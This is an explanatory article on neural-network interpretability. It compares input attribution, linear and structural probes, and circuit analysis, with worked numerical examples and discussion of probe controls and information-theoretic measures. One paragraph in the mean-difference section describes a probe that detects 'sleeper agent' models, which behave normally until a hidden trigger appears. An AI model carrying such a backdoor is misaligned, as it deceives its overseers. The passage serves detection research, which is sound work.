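# Probing and representation analysis: explaining neural networks at a level between input attribution and circuits

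## What do input attribution, probing and circuit analysis each explain?

Probing and representation analysis are methods for finding out what a trained neural network encodes in its internal activity. They are part of interpretability, the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do. It is needed because engineers specify only how a network learns. Training then sets millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read what the network has learned directly from them.

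Input attribution identifies which parts of an input, such as words or pixels, influenced a neural network's output. Probing tests whether the network's internal activity encodes a concept that a person can name and label in examples, such as positive sentiment. Circuit analysis identifies which internal components carry out a behaviour and how information passes between them. All three are easiest to compare in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

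### How a transformer turns text into activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use for experiments, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain, each layer works by addition. Its attention heads move information between tokens: a head computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result to the current token's vector. A feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then transforms each token's vector separately and adds its own output.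 Leaving out a rescaling step, a vector h passes through a layer like this:

h′ = h + attention output

h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running vector is called the residual stream. Each component only adds to it, so its value after any layer is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of every component so far. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

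An activation is the vector a layer produces at a given token of an input. A direction is a fixed vector w in the same space, and the dot product w·h measures how far an activation h extends along it. In a two-dimensional example with w = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 1) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, while (−2, −1) scores −2.0. If positive reviews tend to produce high scores along w and negative reviews low ones, w works as a sentiment scale.

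Two hypotheses explain why researchers look for directions rather than single neurons. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network encodes a concept as a direction. The dot product of an activation with that direction would then measure the concept's strength, and adding the direction to the activation would shift the output accordingly. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a useful approximation with known exceptions. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them slightly overlapping directions. A single neuron may then respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars (an example from Bereska and Gavves, 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*).

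### One film review, three explanations

This example and its numbers are invented. A twelve-layer language model receives the text "The plot is thin but the acting is superb. Overall the film was". Its logit for "great" is 3.0 higher than its logit for "awful", so it favors a positive verdict on the film.

Occlusion, one method of input attribution, removes one word at a time and records the change in the output. Removing "superb" lowers the difference between the two logits from 3.0 to 0.2, so "superb" scores +2.8. Removing "thin" raises it to 4.1, so "thin" scores −1.1. "Plot" scores +0.1. Occlusion needs only the model's outputs and one extra run per word. Two other popular methods, LIME and SHAP, also perturb the input. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies, and SHAP divides the output among the words by a rule from game theory. Gradient methods calculate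 how sensitive the output is to a small change in each word's vector. They need the model's weights, but a single backward pass covers every word. Integrated gradients refines this approach by averaging the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input, which takes more passes.

The occlusion scores show at most that removing "superb" from this text changes the model's preference for "great" more than removing any other word does. The analyst still doesn't know what the model did with the word.

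To build a probe, the analyst collects labelled positive and negative reviews, records the model's activations on them, and trains a small classifier on each layer to predict the label. On the review above, the score at "superb" is about 2 from the first layer on. At the final token, "was", it stays near 0 through layer 5, then reaches 1.4 at layer 6 and 2.5 at layer 10. Probing requires access to activations and a set of labels, but little computation. The analyst can now claim that sentiment is decodable at the final token from layer 6 onward, but still doesn't know whether the model uses that information to choose "great" or how the information reached that token.

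Circuit analysis addresses both questions. A circuit is a subgraph of the network whose components and connections together carry out a behaviour. Analysts find circuits mainly by activation patching. The analyst runs the model on a second review with "dreadful" in place of "superb" and saves the activations. During a new run on the original review, the analyst replaces one component's output with the saved version and measures the effect on the logits. In the invented model, a head in layer 3 copies sentiment from "superb" to "film". Two heads in layer 6 read from both words and write to the final token, and the MLP in layer 9 turns the result into a higher logit for "great". Patching the three heads together changes the logit difference from 3.0 to −2.4. The analyst can then claim that these components produce much of the logit difference on reviews of this form.

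Such a claim takes far more work to establish, and requires overwriting activations as well as reading them. Ferrando and colleagues list three difficulties: researchers must design suitable prompts and counterfactual versions of them, isolating the important subgraph requires human inspection and domain knowledge, and later components may compensate for a patched one, which hides its role. Algorithms now do part of the search. Edge attribution patching, for example, estimates the importance of every connection from two forward passes and one backward pass. Working out what each component does has been slower to automate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) notes that earlier circuit studies typically took substantial time and several researchers, and describes a system in which AI agents analyse the components one by one. *ADAG* (2026) presents a pipeline that traces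 a circuit, groups features with similar roles, and has a language model describe the groups and check the descriptions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the same labelling step. Circuit analysis therefore takes less human time than it used to, but Barez and colleagues point out that most circuit-discovery methods explain only the choice of one particular token, and that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is much harder to trace.

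### The same analysis on a real model

The invented circuit resembles one that Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found in GPT-2 small. They wrote short film reviews from a template. Each review had one adjective and one verb of matching sentiment and ended with "This movie is". They used five methods to find a sentiment direction, including subtracting the average negative activation from the average positive one and training a linear probe. In the first layer, the resulting directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Their cosine similarity with a random direction was at most 0.02.

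Layer-by-layer scores along such a direction showed the effect of negation. In a phrase like "Don't doubt it", the activation at "doubt" starts out negative, because the word alone is negative, and turns positive as later layers incorporate the context. Over 27 examples, the score changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method that produced the direction. This representation-level method showed where the change happens but not how the network computes it. Tigges and colleagues suspected that MLPs do much of the computation but left the mechanism to future research.

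Circuit analysis traced the computation for the film reviews to nine of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads write sentiment to the word "movie" near the end of the prompt. Others read from the adjective, the verb and "movie", and write to the final token. The model thus stores a summary of the sentiment at "movie". Attribution scores for the input words would not reveal this, since "movie" contributes no sentiment of its own.

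Tigges and colleagues then combined the two levels by patching the circuit's activations at the adjective and verb along the sentiment direction alone, which flipped 58.3% of the predictions. Patching those activations in every direction flipped 97%. The single direction therefore carries much of what the circuit uses but misses a sizeable part. The circuit covers only one template in a small model, and the researchers searched almost entirely among attention heads.

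### Known weaknesses of input attribution

Input attribution takes less labour than probing or circuit analysis. Several results show that its scores are easy to misinterpret, even though they look simple.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps for image classifiers depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM gave essentially the same maps throughout, so their maps cannot explain what the network learned. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the rank correlation of the signed scores with the original ones dropped to about zero, a change that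 visual inspection alone would have missed.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes this test, arguing that Adebayo and colleagues discarded the signs of the scores in some comparisons and that a method can fail for reasons other than insensitivity to the weights, such as the choice of task. These objections don't undermine the principle that a good attribution method should respond to the model's parameters.

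Attribution methods also disagree with one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 had often met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The team then compared six attribution methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and integrated gradients. On a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their top eleven words in the same rank. Agreement was higher when order did not count, and two closely related gradient methods shared 61% of their top words. The same problem occurs with language models. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), LIME and a version of integrated gradients picked the same most important item in only about a fifth of 10,880 question-answering examples. The paper attributes the gap to differences in how the methods define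 importance, so two conflicting scores may both be correct under their own definitions, but a practitioner cannot tell this from a ranked list of words alone.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for reasonably flexible models, a user who relies on scores from a complete and linear attribution method may do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to changing a feature. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

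This can happen in a model with one input feature. Suppose that as the input moves from the baseline to its actual value, the output rises and then falls steeply back to where it started. Completeness requires a score of zero because the outputs at the two ends are equal, yet a small change to the input would change the output sharply. Similarly, a positive score does not guarantee that increasing a feature will raise the output. The theorem concerns the worst case over possible models, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend stating the question exactly, then answering it by running the model many times on altered inputs.

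*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes further choices that arise with language models. The output to explain might be one token's logit, the probability of a whole answer, or whether the answer is correct. The input units might be tokens, sentences or retrieved documents. Even with a fixed target, many tokens are possible at the next position, and a score can mix grammar with meaning. Contrastive attribution explains only why the model scored one token above another, such as "has" above "have". The film example used the difference between "great" and "awful" for the same reason. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) fixes both the prompt and the response before comparing token-attribution methods on six language models.

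### How surveys classify the methods

Bereska and Gavves divide interpretability into four approaches. Behavioural methods treat the model as a black box and relate its inputs to its outputs. Attributional methods use gradients to trace an output to parts of the input. Concept-based methods search the learned representations for high-level concepts. Mechanistic methods try to uncover the precise causal steps from input to output. Bereska and Gavves call the concept-based approach top-down because it begins with a concept a person has chosen, and the mechanistic approach bottom-up because it begins with neurons, layers and connections. Probing and most of the representation analysis in later sections are top-down.

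Barez and colleagues use nearly the same four groups, and the table summarizes their account of the trade-offs. Their examples include red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke harmful outputs) and concept bottleneck models (networks that must base their predictions on concepts chosen in advance). Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn a large dictionary of directions from activations without labels.

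| Approach | What it does | Strengths | Uses and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural (benchmarks, red-teaming) | Examines outputs for given inputs | Fast, with broad coverage | Monitoring and triage; does not reveal internal computation |
| Input attribution (SHAP, saliency maps) | Finds the inputs that most influence an output | Works at scale, token by token | Auditing and debugging; covers influence, not mechanism |
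| Concept-based (probes, concept bottleneck models) | Relates activations to named concepts, or builds the concepts in | Reveals encoded information and gives targets for intervention | Locating information, auditing, early detection; not mechanistic without a causal test |
| Mechanistic (circuits, SAEs) | Analyses internal computation and causal structure | Can reveal algorithms and allow targeted changes | Questions that need causal understanding; costly in computation |

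Barez and colleagues place concept-based methods in a "middle ground" because they look inside the network but usually establish correlations rather than causes. They define mechanistic interpretability as work that engages with a model's internals and supports causal claims through intervention. Probing alone meets only the first condition, so they do not count it as mechanistic. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) instead divides mechanistic research into semantic interpretation, which studies what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which studies the operations it performs on those representations. Probes and learned dictionaries, including SAEs, are semantic under this scheme, and circuits are algorithmic, whereas the table groups SAEs with circuits.

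Part of this dispute is about names, but whether a model uses the information that can be decoded from it is a question of evidence. This distinction does not follow the boundaries between the categories. A probing study tests a cause when the researcher removes the probe's direction from the activations, or adds more of it, and measures the effect on the output. Barez and colleagues accept such a study as mechanistic. Attribution can also extend beyond the input, since edge attribution patching applies gradients to internal connections instead of input words. The nodes of a circuit can be directions as well as attention heads, so a circuit study may start from directions that a representation-level method has already found.

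## How is a probe built, and what does its score measure?

Most probes are linear. They score an activation along a direction, like the sentiment scale in the previous section, and compare the score with a threshold. Training a probe means finding that direction without changing the network.

### The procedure

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a small study run entirely on one laptop, illustrates each step. It tested whether language models distinguish six kinds of moral concern, such as care versus harm and loyalty versus betrayal.

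Building a probe starts with labelled examples, here 40 pairs of sentences for each concern. One sentence in each pair involves the concern, and the other is neutral but similar in length, grammar and topic. The sentences are matched because a probe can use any difference between the two groups to tell them apart. If the moral sentences were longer, for example, a probe could score well by detecting length.

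Next, the researcher runs the network on every sentence and saves the activations. In OLMo-2 1B, a model from the research institute Ai2, one pass gives a vector of 2,048 numbers for each token at each of 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson averaged these vectors over the tokens to get one vector per sentence at each layer. He then trained a separate probe on each layer, using 32 of the 40 pairs.

The other eight pairs were for testing. A probe with 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences can almost always separate those sentences perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only its accuracy on new examples is informative. With only sixteen test sentences, however, each mistake lowers accuracy by about six percentage points.

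A probe may also classify well even if slightly different training data would have given it a different direction. To check for this, Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training pairs with replacement 200 times, retrained the probe each time, and counted the original direction as stable if its average cosine similarity with the new directions was above 0.8.

Repeating this at every layer gives a curve that shows where the concept becomes decodable. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to analyse the whole curve as well as its peak. A researcher who picks the layer with the best test score will overestimate that layer's score, so a fair estimate needs a third set of examples.

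### Two ways to find the direction

Logistic regression is the standard way to train a linear probe. It turns an activation h into a probability p that the example is positive:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimize the average of the following loss, where the label y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one:

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

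The loss is near zero when p is close to the label and very large for a confident mistake. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. If some direction separates the training examples perfectly, the weights can keep growing, so researchers penalize large weights or stop training early.

The mean-difference method needs no training. It subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones:

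w = μ₊ − μ₋

Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built this way in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. The contrasting prompts asked whether the model was doing something dangerous, with the answer "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. They contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The difference between the two versions' average activations at the final token still separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues argued that the activations for triggered and ordinary inputs lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. If so, the high score does not show that this direction represents danger.

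### A worked example

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers. Two positive examples have activations (2, 1) and (3, 2), and two negative examples have (0, 1) and (1, 0). The averages are (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5), so the mean difference is w = (2, 1). The positive examples score 6.5 on average and the negative ones 1.5, so the midpoint threshold is 4. The last row of the table adds a new negative example.

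| Activation | Label | Score along (2, 1) | Prediction at threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | positive | 5 | positive |
| (3, 2) | positive | 8 | positive |
| (0, 1) | negative | 1 | negative |
| (1, 0) | negative | 2 | negative |
| (2, 2), new | negative | 6 | positive (false alarm) |

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, drops from 100% to 80% with the new example. Raising the threshold to 7 would remove the false alarm, but the probe would then miss the positive example that scores 5, so accuracy would stay at 80%.

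AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so it does not depend on a threshold. Among the original four points, both positives outscore both negatives, so AUROC is 1. With the new point, there are six positive-negative pairs. The positive example scores higher in five of them and lower in one (5 against 6), which lowers AUROC to 5/6, or about 0.83. A real evaluation would use only held-out examples.

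Logistic regression without a penalty approaches a different direction, (1, 1), on the same four training points. The positives then score 3 and 5, and the negatives both score 1. The new negative scores 4, so it still causes a false alarm, and AUROC is again 5/6. Two probes can therefore have the same AUROC but different directions.

Accuracy is easy to misread when positives are rare. If one input in a hundred is positive, a probe that always outputs "negative" is 99% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5. However, a practitioner cannot tell from AUROC how many false alarms to expect at the threshold in use. The midpoint is a convenient default, but the threshold should depend on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a miss.

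### Which token to read

In a language model that reads from left to right, only the last token's activation can reflect the whole sentence, so a probe for a property of the sentence often uses that activation. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used the activation at the full stop because earlier work had found that it captures the content of the preceding sentence.

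Averaging over all tokens avoids having to choose one, but it can dilute a brief signal. If one token out of fifty scores 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.1. Taking the highest score preserves the signal, but random noise in any of the fifty scores could push it over the threshold. For properties of single words, such as grammatical role, the model may have split the word into several tokens, in which case researchers usually average over the pieces, as in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025).

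### Ease of reading and amount of information

Linear probes became a general tool for studying deep networks with Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. Their probes predicted the categories that image networks had learned to recognize. For several categories, the probe has one row of weights for each, and a softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

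p = softmax(Wh + b)

One of the networks was ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A probe on the raw image was wrong on 99% of held-out photographs. The error was 94% after the first block of layers, 77% around the middle and 31% after the last block, and it fell at almost every step. Some of the improvement may come from the later probes having far more inputs. The early layers produce too many numbers for a probe of manageable size, so Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole image. This left three numbers for the raw image, one per color channel, and 2,048 for the last block.

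A linear probe's score measures how easily a weighted sum can extract a concept from a layer. This is why the error can fall from one layer to the next, even though each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output and so cannot contain more information about the photograph. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a picture of a lion and the same picture as a page of hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person in danger could use only the picture. Similarly, a layer can score low even if it contains all the relevant information, because the information may be in a form that a weighted sum cannot read.

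A probe can also score well on a network that has not been trained. Alain and Bengio trained probes on a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, and its random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A trained network's score therefore needs a baseline for comparison. The next section covers baselines and the related problem of probes powerful enough to compute the answer themselves.

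### Probes for structure

The probes so far assign a label to one activation. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether a network encodes the grammatical structure of a whole sentence. Linguists can draw this structure as a tree that links each word to the words that depend on it. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away even though it comes right before "was" in the sentence.

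The structural probe looks for a matrix B that makes distances between activations match distances in the tree:

d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations of two words. Training minimizes the average gap between d(i, j)² and the number of links, over all pairs of words in sentences that linguists have parsed. To get a tree for a new sentence, the researcher computes all the distances and finds the set of links that joins every word at the lowest total distance (the minimum spanning tree).

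Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice, and geometry may explain why. If a word has three neighbors in the tree, each neighbor is one link from the word and two links from the other neighbors. Ordinary distances cannot match these link counts exactly, because the word would have to lie halfway between every pair of neighbors. Squared distances can match them if the three links point in perpendicular directions, because the squared distance between two neighbors is then 1 + 1 = 2 by the Pythagorean theorem.

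On BERT-large, a language model that Google released in 2018, the probe recovered 82.5% of the links in held-out sentences at layer 15. Linking each word to the next recovered 48.9%, and the best baseline, a network layer with random weights on top of context-free word vectors, recovered 59.8%. The matrix B needed to keep only 64 to 128 of the 1,024 dimensions, so the tree occupies a small part of the activation. A second probe represented a word's depth in the tree as the squared length of its transformed activation and identified the root in about 90% of sentences.

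*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with a simple parser that has the same number of parameters, and the parser scored 11.1 points higher in English. Hewitt and Manning had expected more flexible probes to parse better, but they wanted to test a strict hypothesis about distances. The 82.5% score therefore measures how well that hypothesis fits and is not an upper limit on the syntax in BERT. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) applies 64-dimensional structural probes throughout the residual stream and counts the recovered links separately for each of 42 grammatical relations, because an average can hide large differences between them.

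Distance alone does not reveal whether a link joins a verb to its subject or to its object, or which of the two words depends on the other. The polar probe, which *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) introduced, adds this information by using the direction from one word to the other. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, extended it from grammar to meaning. Their texts describe family trees, metro maps, arrangements of objects and similar structures, as in "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt." For two entities i and j, the probe computes

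δ = B(hᵢ − hⱼ)

The length of δ predicts how many relations separate the two entities. The cosine similarity between δ and a learned vector for each type of relation, such as "left of", predicts the type.

Related entities tend to appear close together in such a description, so a probe could succeed by measuring word order. To rule this out, Diego-Simón and colleagues shuffled the sentences, added a question at the end that listed all the entities in a fixed order, and read the activations there.

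In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted distances at layers 12 to 15 had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the true distances, where 1 would mean the same ordering. The correlation for relation types was between 0.5 and 0.7. Both were near zero in a version of the model with random weights, so this structure, unlike the digit categories, depends on training. Performance fell as the number of entities grew, and unfamiliar entity names lowered it much more than unfamiliar wordings of the relations. A polar probe can represent a family tree only approximately, because adding two directions gives the same result in either order, while the mother of someone's father is not the father of their mother.

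### Why a linear probe often works

Researchers prefer linear probes partly because they take little compute to train and their weights can be reused as a direction in activation space. It is less obvious why linear probes should work in a network with many nonlinear steps.

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the architecture requires concepts to be encoded linearly. The step that produces the logits is linear, and so is the way attention heads copy information from a token. If one of these linear maps extracts a concept as the score w·h, where h is the activation and w is a fixed vector, then two activations with the same score can differ only at right angles to w. The part of the activation that matters for the concept therefore lies along the same direction in every context.

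The argument applies only to concepts that a linear map extracts. It explains why such a concept has a fixed direction, but not how many of a network's concepts can be extracted linearly. MLPs apply nonlinear functions to the residual stream and can in principle use information that no single direction captures.

The same paper shows that this can happen. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear output with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, compared with only about 20% for a linear probe on the same activations. In some runs the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circular pattern, and the linear probe then succeeded too.

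The theory also predicts that a word provides the direction for its own concept, so the activation for "France" should resemble the one for "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Saurez and colleagues compared class names with indirect descriptions in Llama 3 8B, using four sets of classes, including countries, animals and emotions. In 86% to 98% of attention heads, the name was more similar to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes. This supports the idea that a concept's direction holds across contexts, although being closer to the right class than to the wrong ones is a much weaker condition than lying along a single direction.

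### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts that look like one thing involve several directions. Reblitz-Richardson's probes for the six moral concerns had an average pairwise cosine similarity of about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The six directions are related but far from identical, so a single probe for "moral content" would fail to separate concerns that the model represents differently.

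Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that cannot be split into separate directions. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are either statistically independent (roughly like the latitude and longitude of a place) or never active together (like dog breeds, if each breed has its own direction). Any other multi-dimensional feature is irreducible.

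Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoder dictionaries and examined the activations each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lay in order around a circle. Intervention experiments indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions that require counting forward from a day or month.

An idealized circle shows why one direction is not enough. If the seven days sit at equal angles on the circle and are measured along the direction that points to Monday, Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. Tuesday and Sunday can't be distinguished by this score, but adding a second, perpendicular direction identifies every day. A linear probe for "Monday" with a threshold of 0.8 would still be perfect, as would similar probes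 for the other six days. Each value of a concept can therefore have a perfect linear probe even if none of the probes reveals how the values are arranged. Engels and colleagues still regard the circle as linear in a broader sense, since it lies in a flat two-dimensional subspace.

Researchers disagree about whether positions between the days on the circle carry meaning. Engels and colleagues found that adding a time of day moves the activation slightly, toward the previous day for early times and toward the next day for late ones, which suggested a continuous scale of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with prompts that gave an exact hour. The hour shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation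 halfway to the next day barely changed the hour that the model predicted, whereas moving it along a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations also formed seven clusters with little between them. The evidence favors seven separate states arranged in a circle. Telling them apart still takes two dimensions, so a single direction is not enough.

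Word order poses another problem for single directions. If an activation were the sum of one vector per concept, "the chef will see the actor" and "the actor will see the chef" would produce the same sum. Zhang and McCoy propose that networks instead combine each word with its role by multiplying every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. Let "chef" be (1, 0) and "actor" (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). If we leave out the verb and add the products for the two nouns, the first sentence becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and the second (0, 1, 1, 0).

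Zhang and McCoy fitted this scheme, followed by a linear transformation, to activations for simple sentences with a subject, a verb and an object. It accounted for more than 60% of the variance in three language models, including Qwen3-8B, and more than 90% in three models built to produce sentence vectors. They also derived linear probes for subject, verb and object directly from the fitted scheme, which performed about as well as probes trained in the usual way. In the small example, the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) detects "chef" as the subject and scores 0 when the chef is the object. The direction (1, 1, 0, 0) detects "chef" in both sentences but does not distinguish subject from object. A probe may learn either direction, depending on whether its training examples include chefs in both roles.

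## Does a high probe score show that the network represents the property?

A high probe score does not by itself show that the network represents the property. It shows that a probe can predict the property from the activations, but the probe may have memorized the answers or may be relying on a related property. Sometimes even a network with random weights yields a similar score. Researchers have developed a control for each of these possibilities. "Represents" also has several meanings: that the information is merely present, that a probe can extract it easily, or that it accounts for much of the variation in the activations.

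### Control tasks and selectivity

In part-of-speech tagging, a probe labels each word in a sentence as a singular noun, an adjective and so on. A powerful probe could identify each word from its activation and memorize the word's usual tag. It would then score well even if the network encoded each word's identity but nothing about its grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, with the same frequencies as the real tags, and used that tag wherever the word appeared. "Run" might always count as an adjective, whatever the sentence. A probe can predict such tags only by memorizing them word by word. Selectivity compares the two tasks:

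selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The network was ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of context-free word vectors. The table shows the results for its first recurrent layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

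The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its extra capacity mostly helped with memorization. Cutting it to ten units barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity. The linear probe learned 71% of the random tags, so linearity alone does not prevent memorization.

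Selectivity can change how a researcher compares layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which is closer to the input, so the probe's higher accuracy there may come from memorizing words. An untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word vectors had a selectivity of only 20.6. Its accuracy was 96.3%, nearly as high as the second layer's, so accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

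Critics question whether low selectivity is always a fault in the probe. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that a lookup table would be the ideal solution to the control task. Knowing a language also involves memorizing words, so a researcher who maximizes selectivity may reject good probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe that prompts the model reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether control-task accuracy comes from the probe alone. An activation that clearly identifies a word also makes its random tag easier to learn, so selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe.

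Control tasks also only partly suit mean-difference directions. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) explains that researchers often compute such a direction from one set of contrasting prompts and apply it unchanged to another, so the control doesn't need to account for the probe's capacity. It compares the direction with two controls, randomized labels and random directions. It measures each difference in units of that control's spread, because the two controls differ more in spread than in average score.

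### Does an activation contain more information than the input?

Pimentel and colleagues also made a more fundamental objection. They treat probing as an attempt to measure the mutual information between a property T, such as a word's tag, and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's average loss in bits cannot be lower than H(T | R), so H(T) minus the loss is a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the tag, and a lower loss gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, and there is no difference between extracting the property and learning the task.

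Under this definition, a perfect probe would return the same value for every network that maps different sentences to different activations, whatever the network had learned. Activations cannot contain more information than the input they are computed from, and if different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain no less. This condition is almost certain to hold for vectors of real numbers. The probe's result would therefore describe how far sentences determine their tags, which is a fact about language.

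Pimentel and colleagues used real probes, which are imperfect, to compare a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, a set of context-free word vectors, in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about the tag was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.23 bits given BERT's activations and to 0.39 bits given the fastText vectors, so BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. In six languages the estimated advantage was zero or negative. For grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in every language, but by at most 12%.

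A negative advantage is impossible in theory, because BERT's activation determines the word and hence its fastText vector. It occurred because the probes had too few examples to learn to extract everything the activations contain. The result therefore depends partly on how hard the information is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues concluded that future work should measure ease of extraction rigorously.

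### Measuring ease of extraction in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed such a measure. Suppose Alice has a set of activations with their labels, and Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe and it gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0.07 bits when p is 0.95. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the description length is the total number of bits needed to send the labels and to give him the probe.

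The online code covers that cost without sending any weights. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels with no probe at all, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

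Here pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. In an invented example, Alice sends eight yes-or-no labels in blocks of two, two and four. The table shows the code length for two properties, one easy to extract and one hard.

| Block | Easy property: p of correct label | Cost in bits | Hard property: p of correct label | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 labels | no probe yet | 2.00 | no probe yet | 2.00 |
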